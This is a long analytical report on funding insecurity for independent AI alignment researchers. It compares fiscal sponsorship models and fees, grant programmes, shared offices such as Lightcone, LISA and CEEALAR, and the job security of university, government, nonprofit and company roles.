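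Personal accounts have a similar bias. People who have given up on alignment rarely keep posting on its forums, which makes independent research look easier to sustain than it is. Those who do write often want something from their readers. They may play down a bad experience with a funder they will have to apply to again, or dwell on their money troubles in the hope of getting help. Writing about their troubles can also change their prospects, as when the engineer's comment about being sick of working alone led to a job. Möhn is more believable than most because he had already decided to leave and wasn't asking for anything, but few people in his position explain their decision publicly.

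Tham and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with everyone on a lab's payroll and tracing them through official records, so the sample didn't depend on who was willing to tell their story. Nobody outside government could do that with tax records for independent alignment researchers. But the LTFF published the names of many people it paid in 2022 and 2023, and most of them have left some public record of where they worked afterwards. Comparing those who had a gap after their grant with those who went straight to another grant would take a few weeks of searching and some emails.

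## What fiscal sponsorship does and does not solve

Richard Möhn paid for his own social insurance, and when his funding stopped he had no employer to keep him on. Fiscal sponsorship might have helped with the insurance. An existing charity receives and administers money for a person or project that isn't a charity, and often employs the researcher too. Sponsorship can also bring in donors who would find it hard to pay an individual directly. But it wouldn't have helped Möhn much once the money ran out, because sponsors generally fund themselves from a share of the same grants.

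### Why paying an individual is harder

When one American charity gives money to another, the recipient has its own legal duty to use it for charitable purposes. An individual has no such duty, so a charity that funds one has to check that the money is used that way. Frey and Thorpe (2026) cite a 1968 ruling by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that lets a charity fund recipients that aren't charities, provided it keeps control over how they use the money and has the records to prove it.

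Record-keeping is a nuisance for a small grantmaker. In *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, Manifund's undated working notes, the staff say they already asked whether each project was for the public benefit before approving it, but concluded that they also had to write down why. Grantees abroad would have to track their spending. The notes quote a warning that a charity can lose its tax exemption by sending money to individuals overseas without such records. They also mention an organisation that the IRS refused to recognise as a charity because it had no records showing that the students it helped were eligible.

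Much of this work is the same for a $20,000 stipend as for a $2M grant, so it takes up a larger share of a small grant. Caleb Parikh counted grants to individuals among the legally complex ones, but added in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement that most of what the fund supported was well within what its host charity could do. He understood that the charity was working on better procedures for the awkward cases.

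Some donors can't pay individuals directly. Many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Ashgro, a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, explains in its *FAQs* that these funds and private foundations are the grantmakers most likely to insist on paying a public charity. An independent researcher whose donor uses such a fund therefore has to find a sponsor first. Manifund points this out in *Why self-fund your regranting* and offers to make the payment instead. Donors can pay a researcher directly from an ordinary bank account, but they can't normally deduct a gift to an individual from their taxable income.

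Funding researchers across borders adds more work. Schmidt Sciences, a large American funder, has to establish that a foreign recipient is equivalent to a US public charity, which can take up to 90 days according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The researcher in India who asked Lightcone Commons for a contract instead of a grant did so because Indian law restricts foreign contributions. The researcher argued that the law exempts payments for services provided in the ordinary course of business.

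### Employee or grant recipient

Lawyers label several forms of sponsorship by letter, and two matter most to researchers. Under Model A, the sponsor signs the agreement with the donor, holds the money, takes a fee and hires the researcher. The project has no separate legal existence, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscally sponsored entities … Model A* explains, so its money, contracts and debts are the sponsor's. The researcher usually still decides what to work on, but the sponsor, as their legal employer, can refuse to pay for anything that doesn't count as charitable.

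Under Model C, the sponsor collects the donation and makes a grant to the researcher, who remains a separate recipient. The law firm Venable (2021) notes that such a project is responsible for its own tax return and employees. The sponsor must still ensure that the money goes to a charitable purpose. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) says that the sponsor may do this by reimbursing expenses instead of paying in advance, and that Model C usually has lower fees and offers less administrative help. Under reimbursement, a researcher who needs $5,000 of computing might have to find the money first.

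| | Sponsor employs the researcher (Model A) | Sponsor passes on a grant (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the donor | Sponsor | Sponsor, which makes a second agreement with the researcher |
| Income tax | Deducted from a salary | Researcher's responsibility |
| Health insurance | Sponsor may provide it, normally out of the project's money | Researcher buys it |
| Work visa | Possible if the sponsor agrees to act as employer | The grant alone rarely helps |
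| Ownership of the work | Sponsor, unless the agreement gives it to the researcher | Researcher, unless the agreement says otherwise |
| If the arrangement ends | Researcher needs the sponsor's agreement to move the project and its money | Researcher keeps the project but may lose unspent money |

The sponsorship agreement can change most of these defaults. Venable's checklist for these agreements includes termination, intellectual property, ownership of the project, insurance and fees. A researcher who publishes everything as they go has little to lose over ownership, but one with a private dataset or $20,000 of unspent money should get written terms on who keeps it.

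Frey and Thorpe also describe a variant in which the sponsor owns the project but pays independent contractors to carry it out. A researcher hired on these terms might have neither an employee's insurance nor ownership of their work. Sponsors have good reason to prefer contractors. Raft Foundation, itself a sponsor, calls taking on employees "by far the riskiest thing fiscal sponsors do", because dismissals and other employment disputes account for so many of the lawsuits and insurance claims against nonprofits.

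It seldom makes sense for one researcher on a twelve-month grant to set up their own charity, even though this would avoid depending on a sponsor. NYLPI's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), part of a legal toolkit for nonprofits, recommends sponsorship for short projects and for individuals with a single project, because it's quicker and cheaper than applying for tax-exempt status.

### Sponsors and what they charge

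Ashgro generally offers Model A. It hires the project lead, does the accounting and tax compliance, and works with projects in most countries. Its fee is typically 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, depending on size and complexity. It gives an independent technical researcher who has just received a grant as an example of a good candidate. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety projects, lists Ashgro as a fiscal sponsor.

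Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that does its own research on AI safety and governance, also hosts a few outside teams. Its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* quotes a fee of about 7 percent of spending and promises a decision within two weeks of an introductory call. But Convergence Analysis wants projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, which excludes most people on the stipends described so far. Two researchers with $60,000 each could qualify if they applied together.

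Lightcone Commons arranges sponsorship itself, so applicants don't have to find a sponsor. If an individual's work qualifies as charitable, the platform provides a sponsor for the grant. If it doesn't, donors who aren't restricted to charitable grants can pay through a company that signs contracts with recipients. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme from the same organisation, also provided sponsors to successful applicants who needed one, through an outside provider called Hack Club Bank, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*.

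The fees work out as follows for a donor who has decided to support a researcher with a $60,000 grant.

| Sponsor | Stated fee | Cost on $60,000 | Left for the researcher's pay and expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5 to 10% of revenue | $3,000 to $6,000 | $54,000 to $57,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | about 7% of spending | about $4,000, but the project is too small | about $56,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | 5% on top of the grant | $3,000, paid by the donor | $60,000 |

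An American employer owes payroll tax of 7.65 percent on top of an employee's salary. If Ashgro takes this tax out of the project's money, the amount left after its fee would cover a salary of about $50,200 to $52,900, before income tax and any health insurance. A self-employed researcher who owed both halves of the tax on $60,000 would be roughly as well off as an employee on $55,700. The fee therefore costs the researcher $2,800 to $5,500 a year in salary, or up to about five weeks' pay.

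A sponsor's fee is high for bookkeeping alone, but low if sponsorship brings in a donor who otherwise couldn't have paid. There is some evidence that it does, because Ashgro refers people looking for examples of its projects to the 2025 recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports organisations. A researcher whose donor is willing to pay them directly gets much less for the fee.

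Manifund's terms are less clear. It is a public charity that has funded 520 projects with $18M and pays individuals as well as organisations, though it can veto any grant. According to its *Ways to give*, Manifund may keep up to 5 percent of general donations to its regranting programme, in which chosen experts each give away part of the money. That isn't a fee for sponsoring someone who brings a grant from elsewhere. In its working notes, Manifund considered handling payments for the LTFF but doubted it was ready. It pooled its money and thought a sponsor should meet higher legal standards than a young charity that sometimes made mistakes with its own grants.

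The AI Alignment Foundation also offers grants and fiscal sponsorship to independent researchers at any time, according to *Funding*, a directory last updated in March 2026. The foundation grew out of AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, and says in *Current openings* that it exists to back bets that typical funding models neglect. Researchers with an unusual agenda may find it the most sympathetic of these sponsors, but they would need to ask about its fee. Anyone who needs a visa should also ask about one before signing up with a sponsor, since neither Ashgro nor Convergence Analysis promises one in its description of its services.

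### Applying to large programmes without an institution

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £1M. The project's rules on individuals seem to contradict each other. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to name a university, nonprofit or company. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) said the lead applicant needed an employment contract with that organisation throughout the grant, which ruled out most doctoral students. Yet the same document welcomed applications from independent researchers and said the project would usually pair them with a sponsoring organisation to receive and manage the money.

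Individuals could apply but needed an organisation before they could be funded. AISI helped with that case by case, but the sponsoring organisation held the agreement and owned any intellectual property by default. If an applicant moved to another university during the project, the agreement ended.

The payment terms were awkward for anyone without savings. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after the recipient had reported on progress, and considered paying in advance only in exceptional cases. A researcher who started on 1 January would have been paid for that month in February at the earliest, unless the sponsor could advance the money. The programme did not necessarily offer longer funding either. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole.

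Newcomers had little chance of a grant from UK AISI, which didn't pay for training and told people changing careers that it was less likely to approve them without evidence of successful work in the field. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 60 projects won grants out of more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, a success rate of at most 7.5 percent. It doesn't give a separate figure for people who applied without an institution.

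AISI previously said that another round would open in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute expects to run more academic grants, which may be harder for an independent researcher to use.

The word "independent" causes part of the confusion. OpenAI announced its $7.5M gift to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, where "independent" meant outside the leading AI companies. That includes the work of salaried professors, so a large gift to independent research in this sense may do very little for people without an employer.

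Schmidt Sciences has stricter written rules. The recipient must have US charitable status or an equivalent by the final stage of selection, so an individual would need an eligible organisation to receive the award on their behalf. It also limits indirect costs to 10 percent of a project. If it counted a sponsor's fee as an indirect cost, a fee at the top of Ashgro's range would use up the whole allowance. Like many alignment funders, it commits money for only a year at a time, even for projects it expects to last about three years.

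Not every funder accepts applications made through a fiscal sponsor. For example, the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency unrelated to AI safety, refuses them from ineligible individuals and organisations. Researchers should therefore check a funder's rules before paying a sponsor to make them eligible.

### Whether a sponsored job is more secure

Fiscal sponsorship gives a researcher more potential funders and may bring better benefits, but it doesn't make the funding last longer. If a donor promises twelve months of pay, the sponsor deducts its fee and can promise employment only until the rest runs out. Sponsorship can also increase the amount someone has to raise. The AI Safety Research Fund, a proposed grantmaker that sought donations on Manifund, planned to spend some of its first money on a fiscal sponsor's fee.

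A sponsor with 50 researchers generally can't use one researcher's grant to cover a gap in another's funding, because the donors gave the money for particular projects. The larger laboratories in Tham and colleagues' study could protect people from such gaps by moving salaries between grants.

A fiscal sponsor could use its fees to build a reserve for paying researchers between grants. Suppose it sponsors 50 researchers who each bring in $60,000 a year, and it adds 2 percentage points to its fee. That raises $60,000 a year, enough to pay six people for two months each. If all 50 had a two-month gap every year, covering them would cost $500,000, so the reserve could pay only about one in eight. It could support many more people if the sponsor used it for loans. The sponsor would keep paying people whose next grant was late, recover the money when the grant arrived, and lose it only if the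 grant never came. Donors would have to let part of a new grant cover earlier salary. This would deal with waits between grant decisions far better than sponsorship does now, but neither Ashgro nor Convergence Analysis advertises anything like it.

Sponsors can also close. AI Safety Support offered fiscal sponsorship, coaching and a newsletter to people entering the field, and then shut down. In the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, one person thought the charity had itself lacked adequate support, and another had used its fiscal sponsorship and found it very helpful. The person who ran it went on to start Ashgro, so some of the experience was kept. But a researcher whose sponsor closes can't assume that another will be ready, or will accept their project on the same terms.

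A fund can outlast the organisation that administers it. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, managed the AI Safety Fund, a pool of over $10M from leading AI companies and philanthropists. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, took over the fund, which brought it closer to the companies whose technology its grantees study. The Forum later announced more than $5M in grants to 11 recipients, all of them organisations. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the remaining money will go to narrowly defined research on urgent problems. Meridian ran a grant programme and did not employ researchers, so its closure is only a rough guide to what would happen to people on a sponsor's payroll.

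When a Model A sponsor closes, a researcher can lose a salary, health insurance and perhaps a visa at once, even if the donor still wants to pay for the work. Under Model C, the researcher already handles most of these things, so the main loss is the channel for receiving grants. Employment by a sponsor is more comfortable, but it makes the researcher more dependent on one small organisation.

Disagreements can end an arrangement too. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* reports a rise in disputes between sponsors and their projects, often over the fees sponsors deduct from project funds. Some began when a sponsor corrected its unlawful or careless practices. Researchers can protect themselves by asking the sponsor to agree that either side must give a few months' notice before leaving, and that any unspent money will then be transferred to another charity. They should ask before the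 grant arrives, because under Model A the money belongs to the sponsor as soon as the donor pays it.

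## Whether shared offices help

A fiscal sponsor can put an independent researcher on a payroll, but the researcher may still work alone at home every day. A shared office lets them work alongside people from several organisations and people with no affiliation. A few shared offices also provide housing.

Shared offices reduce some kinds of insecurity more than others. They provide a desk and lunch, which an employer would normally supply. Criticism from colleagues can improve a researcher's papers, and those colleagues may act as references when the grant ends. Introductions may lead to a job or a new funder. Cheap food and housing make savings last longer. But offices rarely promise anyone an income, and they can't make funders commit for longer or give earlier notice of a refusal.

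### Berkeley and London

Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka's organisation, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021. Lightcone (2023) estimates that 500 to 600 people used them over a year and a half, including guests and people who came to parties. About 100 had more or less permanent access. Three small organisations had their main office there, and individual researchers worked alongside them.

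Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. Adding $75,000 a year for staff time brings the total to about $1.4M a year, or $14,000 for each person with permanent access. Lightcone later reported spending $2.25M in a year on the offices and two other leased properties, so the cost per person could be as high as $22,500. If each member also cost donors $100,000 a year, the LTFF's typical stipend, the offices had to make members 14 to 22 percent more productive to match the value of funding more researchers. That gain is plausible for someone who would otherwise work alone, but a lot to expect for someone who already has good colleagues.

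Lightcone admitted people whose work its staff respected and people in good standing with effective altruism, which could mean having a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. It kept out people who had broken important norms and some it thought others would dislike being around. Habryka later regretted giving in to pressure to exclude interesting people who were slightly awkward.

He had thought of the offices as a way to speed up a community that was roughly on track to solve important problems. After FTX collapsed, he trusted that community much less and worried that helping it grow might do harm. He didn't give a lack of money as his reason for closing the offices. A colleague who helped run them complained that a second site took up too much staff time and that members did little to help each other improve. The colleague also thought few new projects had come from collaborations there,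 except between people who already had a long history together. He named John Wentworth's sessions on ways of framing problems among the exceptions.

Staff told members on 26 January 2023 that the offices would close on 24 March. This gave them eight weeks' notice, more than many grantees get when they are refused funding. Lightcone also offered to introduce members to the landlord, who rented private offices for $1,000 to $6,000 a month. Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that mainly hosts events and programmes and charges for most of what it offers. In early 2025 it had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team, so it hasn't replaced most of the lost desks.

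The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Marius Hobbhahn joined its advisory board, and his company, Apollo Research, moved in. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argue that people are less productive alone and that funders should mostly support those with mentors or collaborators. By early 2025 LISA had five full-time staff and hosted several training programmes and researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities.

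A hot desk (any desk free that day) at LISA cost £450 a month in August 2025, and weekday lunches and dinners cost another £340. Together they come to £9,480 a year, more than a fifth of the $55,000 stipend that the LTFF's imaginary graduate received. LISA offers some people lower rates, which it can do partly because donors cover much of its budget. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space* records another of £640,000 over two years.

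LISA planned to admit mainly people with a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference. An individual can now join as a visiting member, a category partly for people who usually work elsewhere. In its *Membership overview*, LISA reserves the right to withdraw anyone's membership at its complete discretion, so a member's desk is no more secure than their grant. The office was still in use in May 2026, when *Saturday AI Safety Studio*, a course for people exploring the field, was due to begin there.

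### Blackpool and Belgrade

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), once known as the EA Hotel, has housed researchers and other effective altruists in Blackpool, a seaside town in the north of England, since 2018. It has room for 15 to 20 residents. They pay between nothing and £900 a month for a room, vegan food and a place to work, according to CEEALAR, and some also receive money for other living costs. Applicants don't need credentials, but they need a clear project and the ability to work without much supervision.

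CEEALAR usually decides within one or two weeks, far sooner than most funders. A first stay lasts at most six weeks. Residents can then ask for extensions of up to three months each, to a maximum of a year, and staff judge these requests partly on progress. CEEALAR presents short first stays as a cheap way to take risks on people, and defenders of small grants make a similar case for those grants. But CEEALAR's staff share a building with the residents and can see how they work, whereas the LTFF mostly relied on progress reports.

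The centre's own position is precarious. In November 2025, it had about four months of money left, and its 19th-century roof was at risk of collapse (CEEALAR, 2025). It reported a funding gap of £330,000, which is more than its full 2026 budget of £270,000, so it is unclear how much it needed. It was still taking applications in April 2026, after its money should have run out, which suggests that it had raised at least some of what it needed.

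A shared office in Belgrade with room for 10 to 15 people cost about €550 a month including utilities, its organiser, Dušan Nešić, told donors in BAIS's *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers* (2024). He began with three months of funding from one donor and offered free desks. The office, later called AI Safety Hub Serbia, then asked €150 a month, about half the usual price in the city, with subsidies for people who needed them.

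Belgrade could also help with legal status, which few offices can do. Russian and Chinese citizens, who often struggle to get visas for Britain or the European Union, could stay in Serbia indefinitely if they crossed the border once a month. Nešić estimated that a residence permit with health and social insurance cost about €500 to start and €300 a month in tax. He gave priority to people from Russia and China.

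Few people used the office. After ten months, one researcher worked there most days and others visited for between a week and a few months. The office cost €550 a month for its one regular user, slightly more than a hot desk in London, but would have cost about €46 each if twelve people had used it regularly. One person who used it later joined a fellowship, and another reached the hiring process at Timaeus, a research organisation.

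The money ran out in 2024, and Nešić paid the rent himself for a while. Austin Chen, who works at Manifund, where the office was raising money, gave another $1,100. He worried that small donations would keep the office open without making it busy enough to be useful. Manifund later recorded a $5,000 donation, but the office's status in 2026 is unclear.

### What a year in Blackpool saves

CEEALAR's 2026 budget of £270,000 comes to £13,500 a year for each of 20 residents. That covers a room, food and workspace but not clothes, phone bills or train fares. If each resident spends £300 a month on those, the total per resident is £17,100 a year, or £1,425 a month.

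*The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)* lists a pay rate of £34,125 a year for fellows in Cambridge, which is a reasonable comparison for London. For Berkeley, the LTFF's typical stipend of $100,000 is about £76,000 at the exchange rate CEEALAR used in its appeal.

| Place | Cost of one year | Saved by living in Blackpool instead | Extra months in Blackpool the saving would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
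| Blackpool (CEEALAR) | £17,100 | | |
| London | £34,125 | £17,025 | 12 |
| Berkeley | about £76,000 | about £58,900 | 41 |

A donor could support someone in Blackpool for about two years for the price of one year in London. With only 15 residents at CEEALAR, the extra time in Blackpool would fall to 7 months for the price of a year in London and 30 months for the price of a year in Berkeley. But the Cambridge fellows get free housing on top of their pay, so a Londoner who rents a flat would probably need more than £34,125. When CEEALAR was spending £12,500 a month on an average of 20 people, each person cost it only £7,500 a year.

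Many researchers would benefit less from moving to Blackpool than the comparison suggests. They also use their stipends to pay taxes, support families and save, and $100,000 partly reflects what people could earn as programmers. Someone with a lease in London would have to pay for both places or give up their home. Residents also have to leave CEEALAR after a year, so nobody could spend the extra 41 months there.

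Cheap housing makes more sense as a way to get through a funding gap. A researcher with £6,000 in savings who spends at the London rate can last just over two months. In Blackpool, paying the full £900 a month for room and board and £300 for everything else, they can last five. That would cover a typical two-month gap and most of the six-month wait for anyone who missed the August deadline for Lightcone Commons. They would still have to win two extensions to stay that long.

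### The office or its members

Shared offices have mostly tried to show that they work by surveying members and listing where they went next. CEEALAR, in Blackpool, reports that residents were 106 percent more productive than they would have been elsewhere. But residents had to guess what they would have done without CEEALAR, and the people asking had given them cheap housing. CEEALAR now requires every guest to complete a survey when they leave, which should at least reduce nonresponse, a problem MATS had with its alumni.

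In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight, who was also one of LISA's advisers, writes that MATS scholars felt more productive in the London office, that many found collaborators there and that one took a job with a member organisation. His account conflicts with the disappointing experience at Lightcone. The scholars were new to the office and part of an organised programme, which may have made it easier to meet people.

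The lists of residents' later jobs are harder to interpret. LISA's residents have gone on to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute. But LISA and those employers all look for good research and strong references, so many residents might have got the same jobs if they had worked from home. CEEALAR (2022) lists alumni at organisations including Redwood Research, Conjecture and OpenAI. CEEALAR asks for less evidence of past success, which makes its list slightly stronger evidence that the office helped, but it doesn't say how many residents found no such work. It also gives longer stays to people who are already making progress, so comparing long stays with short ones wouldn't show much about the effect of staying there.

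In a few cases, an office seems to have made a real difference. The organisers of a British machine-learning bootcamp met at CEEALAR and ran the bootcamp with CEEALAR's help. One of them later co-founded ML4Good, which had an 18-month grant to run 18 more bootcamps. The organisers might have met somewhere else, but it's at least clear how the residence helped.

A better test would compare people an office accepted with similar people it turned away. When CEEALAR has more good applicants than rooms, it could choose among them by lottery and follow both groups. It already plans to contact former residents after 6, 12 and 24 months, and asking unsuccessful applicants the same questions would add little work. The questions should cover months without pay, job changes and research output. Outsiders should judge the research without knowing who had a room.

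The main difficulty is sample size. If 70 percent of residents and 50 percent of non-residents were still doing alignment research after a year, a study would need about 93 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. CEEALAR hosted 66 people in most of 2025, and not all of them worked on AI, so a lottery would take at least two or three years to produce a clear answer.

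Lightcone's closure offers another possible test, because about 100 people lost their desks on the same day for reasons that had little to do with how well any one of them was working. Somebody could compare their output before and after March 2023 with that of similar researchers whose offices stayed open. FTX's collapse had disrupted the whole field a few months earlier, so a before-and-after comparison alone wouldn't be enough, but a comparison group in the same city would have faced the same shortage of money. Much of the necessary information is in public papers and posts.

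### Expensive cities, shared opinions and shared donors

Most offices open where AI researchers already live, and those places are expensive. LISA chose London because the leading AI companies have offices there and government is nearby. Austin Chen writes in *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF* that he opened a space in San Francisco because so much important AI work happens there, while the safety offices were all across the bay in Berkeley. For a researcher who moves to London to be near colleagues, the £450 desk may be a smaller expense than the higher cost of living. By the comparison above, a donor pays about £17,000 a year more to support a researcher in London than in Blackpool.

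Shared offices in cheaper towns don't give researchers access to the same people. Belgrade was affordable and had useful visa rules, but most of the desks there were empty. CEEALAR, in Blackpool, has avoided empty desks by housing everyone in the same building, but it is four hours from London according to its own directions. It is probably better for someone who already has a project and needs time to work on it than for someone who needs to meet employers.

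Sharing an office may also make researchers' opinions more alike. Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that several believed they did better work after getting some distance from it, though he said he didn't know whether their output had improved. His colleague had heard that it was sometimes impossible to tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or were working out what would earn rewards. A researcher who eats lunch every day with the people whose approval leads to grants may find it harder to do what Wentworth did and start from an unusual description of the problem.

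LISA's founders said they would guard against this by supporting a wide range of research agendas, but also that they would select members for "cultural fit", which could easily work against that aim. Visiting an office two days a week might give an independent researcher most of the useful criticism with less pressure to conform. LISA's daily rate of £30 makes this possible for anyone within reach of London.

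For people on short grants, the most serious objection to shared offices is that both depend on the same donors. Lightcone got most of its money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with help from FTX in 2022, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. CEEALAR (2024) announced a full year of funding from the EA Infrastructure Fund, the LTFF's sister fund, which had refused to pay for the Belgrade office. If those donors cut back, a researcher could lose a grant and a desk at the same time, and a CEEALAR resident could also lose their home.

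Donors can also change what an office offers. CEEALAR plans a three-month AI safety fellowship, partly because funders find a defined programme easier to assess than cheap housing for people with their own projects. One commenter objected that the field already had plenty of fellowships and needed somewhere people could work "without constantly performing for funders". CEEALAR replied that it would keep its open-ended stays. That seems wise, since few other places offer them.

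Offices can depend less on donors by charging members. Only 16 percent of CEEALAR's budget came from sources other than institutions in late 2025, and it hoped to reach 30 percent. Lightcone concluded from its experience that it should charge whenever possible, because relationships were less sycophantic when people paid. But someone between grants may gain the most from company and introductions and be least able to afford £450 a month, and the subsidies that would let them stay also come from donors.

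## Whether other research jobs are safer

Independent research looks less secure than a permanent job, but other alignment jobs can be insecure too. Some alignment researchers are doctoral students or university staff whose funding has an end date, and others work for nonprofits that depend on the same donors as independent researchers do.

### Contracts, notice and benefits

The United Kingdom is a good place to compare these jobs because it has alignment researchers in each of them and its public bodies publish their terms.

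British doctoral students receive much less money per year than independent researchers on LTFF grants, but they can plan much further ahead. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of British doctorates. Its *Guidance for training grant holders* gives a minimum stipend of £21,805 for 2026–27, and funding usually lasts three and a half to four years. Over three and a half years, that comes to about £76,300, almost exactly what the LTFF typically paid an independent researcher for one year.

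Most UKRI-funded students aren't employees, and UKRI tells universities to avoid giving them an employment contract by accident. The University of Cambridge told these students, in its rules for the period up to September 2025, that they had no statutory right to maternity leave, though UKRI's own terms provided some. UKRI also allows up to 52 weeks of medical leave and expects universities to have a complaints procedure that follows an ombudsman's advice. An independent researcher who falls ill for six months can usually only ask the funder for an extension.

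Fixed-term researchers are employees, but their contracts are often short. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, advertised a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465. At Cambridge, 69 percent of research staff had fixed-term contracts and 13 percent had contracts of a year or less, according to a union report described in Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of Cambridge researchers on temporary contracts*. These figures came from the university's own staff data, not from the union's survey, which the university criticised, in a reply that Times Higher Education also printed, for reaching under 3 percent of researchers.

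When a fixed term ends, most British universities pay only the redundancy money the law requires, according to Research Professional News. Only the University of Manchester said it offered better paid notice. The law requires no redundancy pay for people with less than two years' service. Someone in their thirties who has just completed two years gets about two weeks' pay, up to a cap.

The UK government's *CSMC April 2015* (2015), a management code for the civil service, says that civil servants have no right to demand notice. But under a 2016 revision, departments normally give three months' notice when they cut the job of someone recruited since November 2016, and five weeks' notice when they end the probationary appointment of someone paid monthly.

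The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a pension, extra paid parental leave and at least 25 days' holiday, according to AISI's *Careers*. Applicants still have reason to check each advert, because its terms can differ from AISI's general information. AISI says it can sponsor visas for technical roles, but AISI's *Research Scientist*, an advert for posts paying £85,000 to £135,000, ruled out sponsorship for that hiring round. The advert also put the pension contribution at £24,624 on a salary of £85,000. That is twice what the careers page implies, because the page counts only base salary, which is about half the total.

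Nonprofits and AI companies set their own terms, but British law requires them to give at least a week's notice once someone has worked there for a month, rising to 12 weeks after 12 years. Many contracts include a longer notice period. In the United States, most employers can dismiss people without notice, so a job at the same AI company may be less secure in San Francisco than in London.

| Arrangement | Length of commitment | Notice | Possible payers | Benefits and legal status | What remains afterwards |
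|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent grantee (any country) | 6 to 12 months | About a month if they apply two months early, otherwise perhaps none | Several funders, many with related donors | Self-employed, with no benefits from the funder | Published work and any savings |
| Doctoral student (UK) | Usually 3.5 to 4 years | End date known from the start | A university, sometimes with money from several grants | Usually not an employee; stipend of at least £21,805; medical leave | A doctorate |
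| Fixed-term university researcher (UK) | Often about 2 years, sometimes under 1 | End date known from the start | Many universities, but one project at a time | Employee, with pension and sick pay | Publications and references |
| Nonprofit employee (UK) | Often no end date, but donations may cover only a year | 1 to 12 weeks by law | Much the same donors as the grantee | Employee, with at least the legal minimum | References from colleagues |
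| Government institute employee (UK) | No end date in AISI's advert | Normally 3 months, or 5 weeks in probation | One government, with many departments | Employee, with a generous pension | References and access to other civil service jobs |
| AI company employee (UK) | Usually no end date | 1 to 12 weeks by law | A few companies with similar fortunes | Employee, often with shares | Savings, references and a well-known employer |

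Independent grantees have the shortest commitment and the weakest benefits, but a nonprofit's staff may also be less secure than their contracts suggest. When the residence in Blackpool had four months of money left, its staff couldn't safely count on being paid for longer than that.

### Eight years or more on insecure contracts

*The systemic marginalisation of long-term casualised researchers in UK higher education* (2025) describes what can happen to people who stay in universities without getting a permanent post. It reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2022, of 179 researchers who had spent at least eight years in insecure research jobs. Forty-four percent had been in such jobs for more than 12 years, and 18 percent for more than 20. Ninety-four percent worked in the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities, and respondents' comments suggested that most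 were in science, engineering or medicine.

Fifty-three percent of respondents officially had open-ended contracts, but these had a review date, when the job would end unless somebody found more project money. British universities use such contracts because government guidance says that fixed-term staff should become open-ended after four years. Only a third of respondents thought moving to one was a meaningful step towards security. Like independent researchers, they stopped being paid when the grant ended.

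Long service didn't reliably lead to a better job. Forty-five percent had applied for a lectureship, the usual route to a permanent post, and 4 percent had secured one. Many had also helped raise the money for their own pay. Of the 149 who had contributed to a grant proposal, 80 thought they had done much of the work without being named as one of its leaders. The most common reason they weren't named was that funders wanted leaders whose jobs would outlast the project.

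The survey can't show how many university researchers end up like this. It left out people who had found permanent posts or quit, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The researcher who ran it was also in a long-term insecure job. Imperial College London's *Quantifying and describing the experiences of long term researchers (LTRs) at Imperial* gives some idea of the scale at one university, where 207 of 1,720 research staff, or 12 percent, had been there for eight years or more.

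This is good evidence against assuming that a university post is secure, but it doesn't show that university researchers are as insecure as independents. Everyone who replied had stayed in research for at least eight years, and as employees they had sick pay and a pension. Their daily finances were probably steadier too. In a report on British researchers with fixed-term contracts, CDICE found that most could pay their everyday bills, but only 29 percent felt financially secure, and 74 percent said such contracts limited long-term plans like buying a home.

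### When working alone might be safer

Virapongse (2022) points out in *Broadening the Knowledge Economy through Independent Scholarship* that academics who stop work to raise a family or deal with a crisis can find it nearly impossible to return. Independent scholars can work part-time and fit their research around the rest of their lives. Virapongse works for the Ronin Institute, which supports independent scholars, and was writing about American research in general.

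Low living costs make it easier for independent researchers to stop and start work. Somebody who lives on $3,000 a month can last six months on $18,000, which they might save or borrow from a relative. The same sum would fund a nonprofit with 20 staff and a $4M annual budget for less than two days. If the nonprofit misses payroll, it may have to dismiss all 20 people at once, and they'll then compete for the same few jobs.

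Employees can live cheaply too, which weakens this argument. A nonprofit researcher who has saved $18,000 can also take six months off, and will probably get some notice before losing the job. Many independents can also lose their funding within the same few months if a fund closes or runs short of money. Stopping is also easier than starting again, and Richard Möhn decided against trying a second time. A researcher whose visa depends on their work may not be able to stop.

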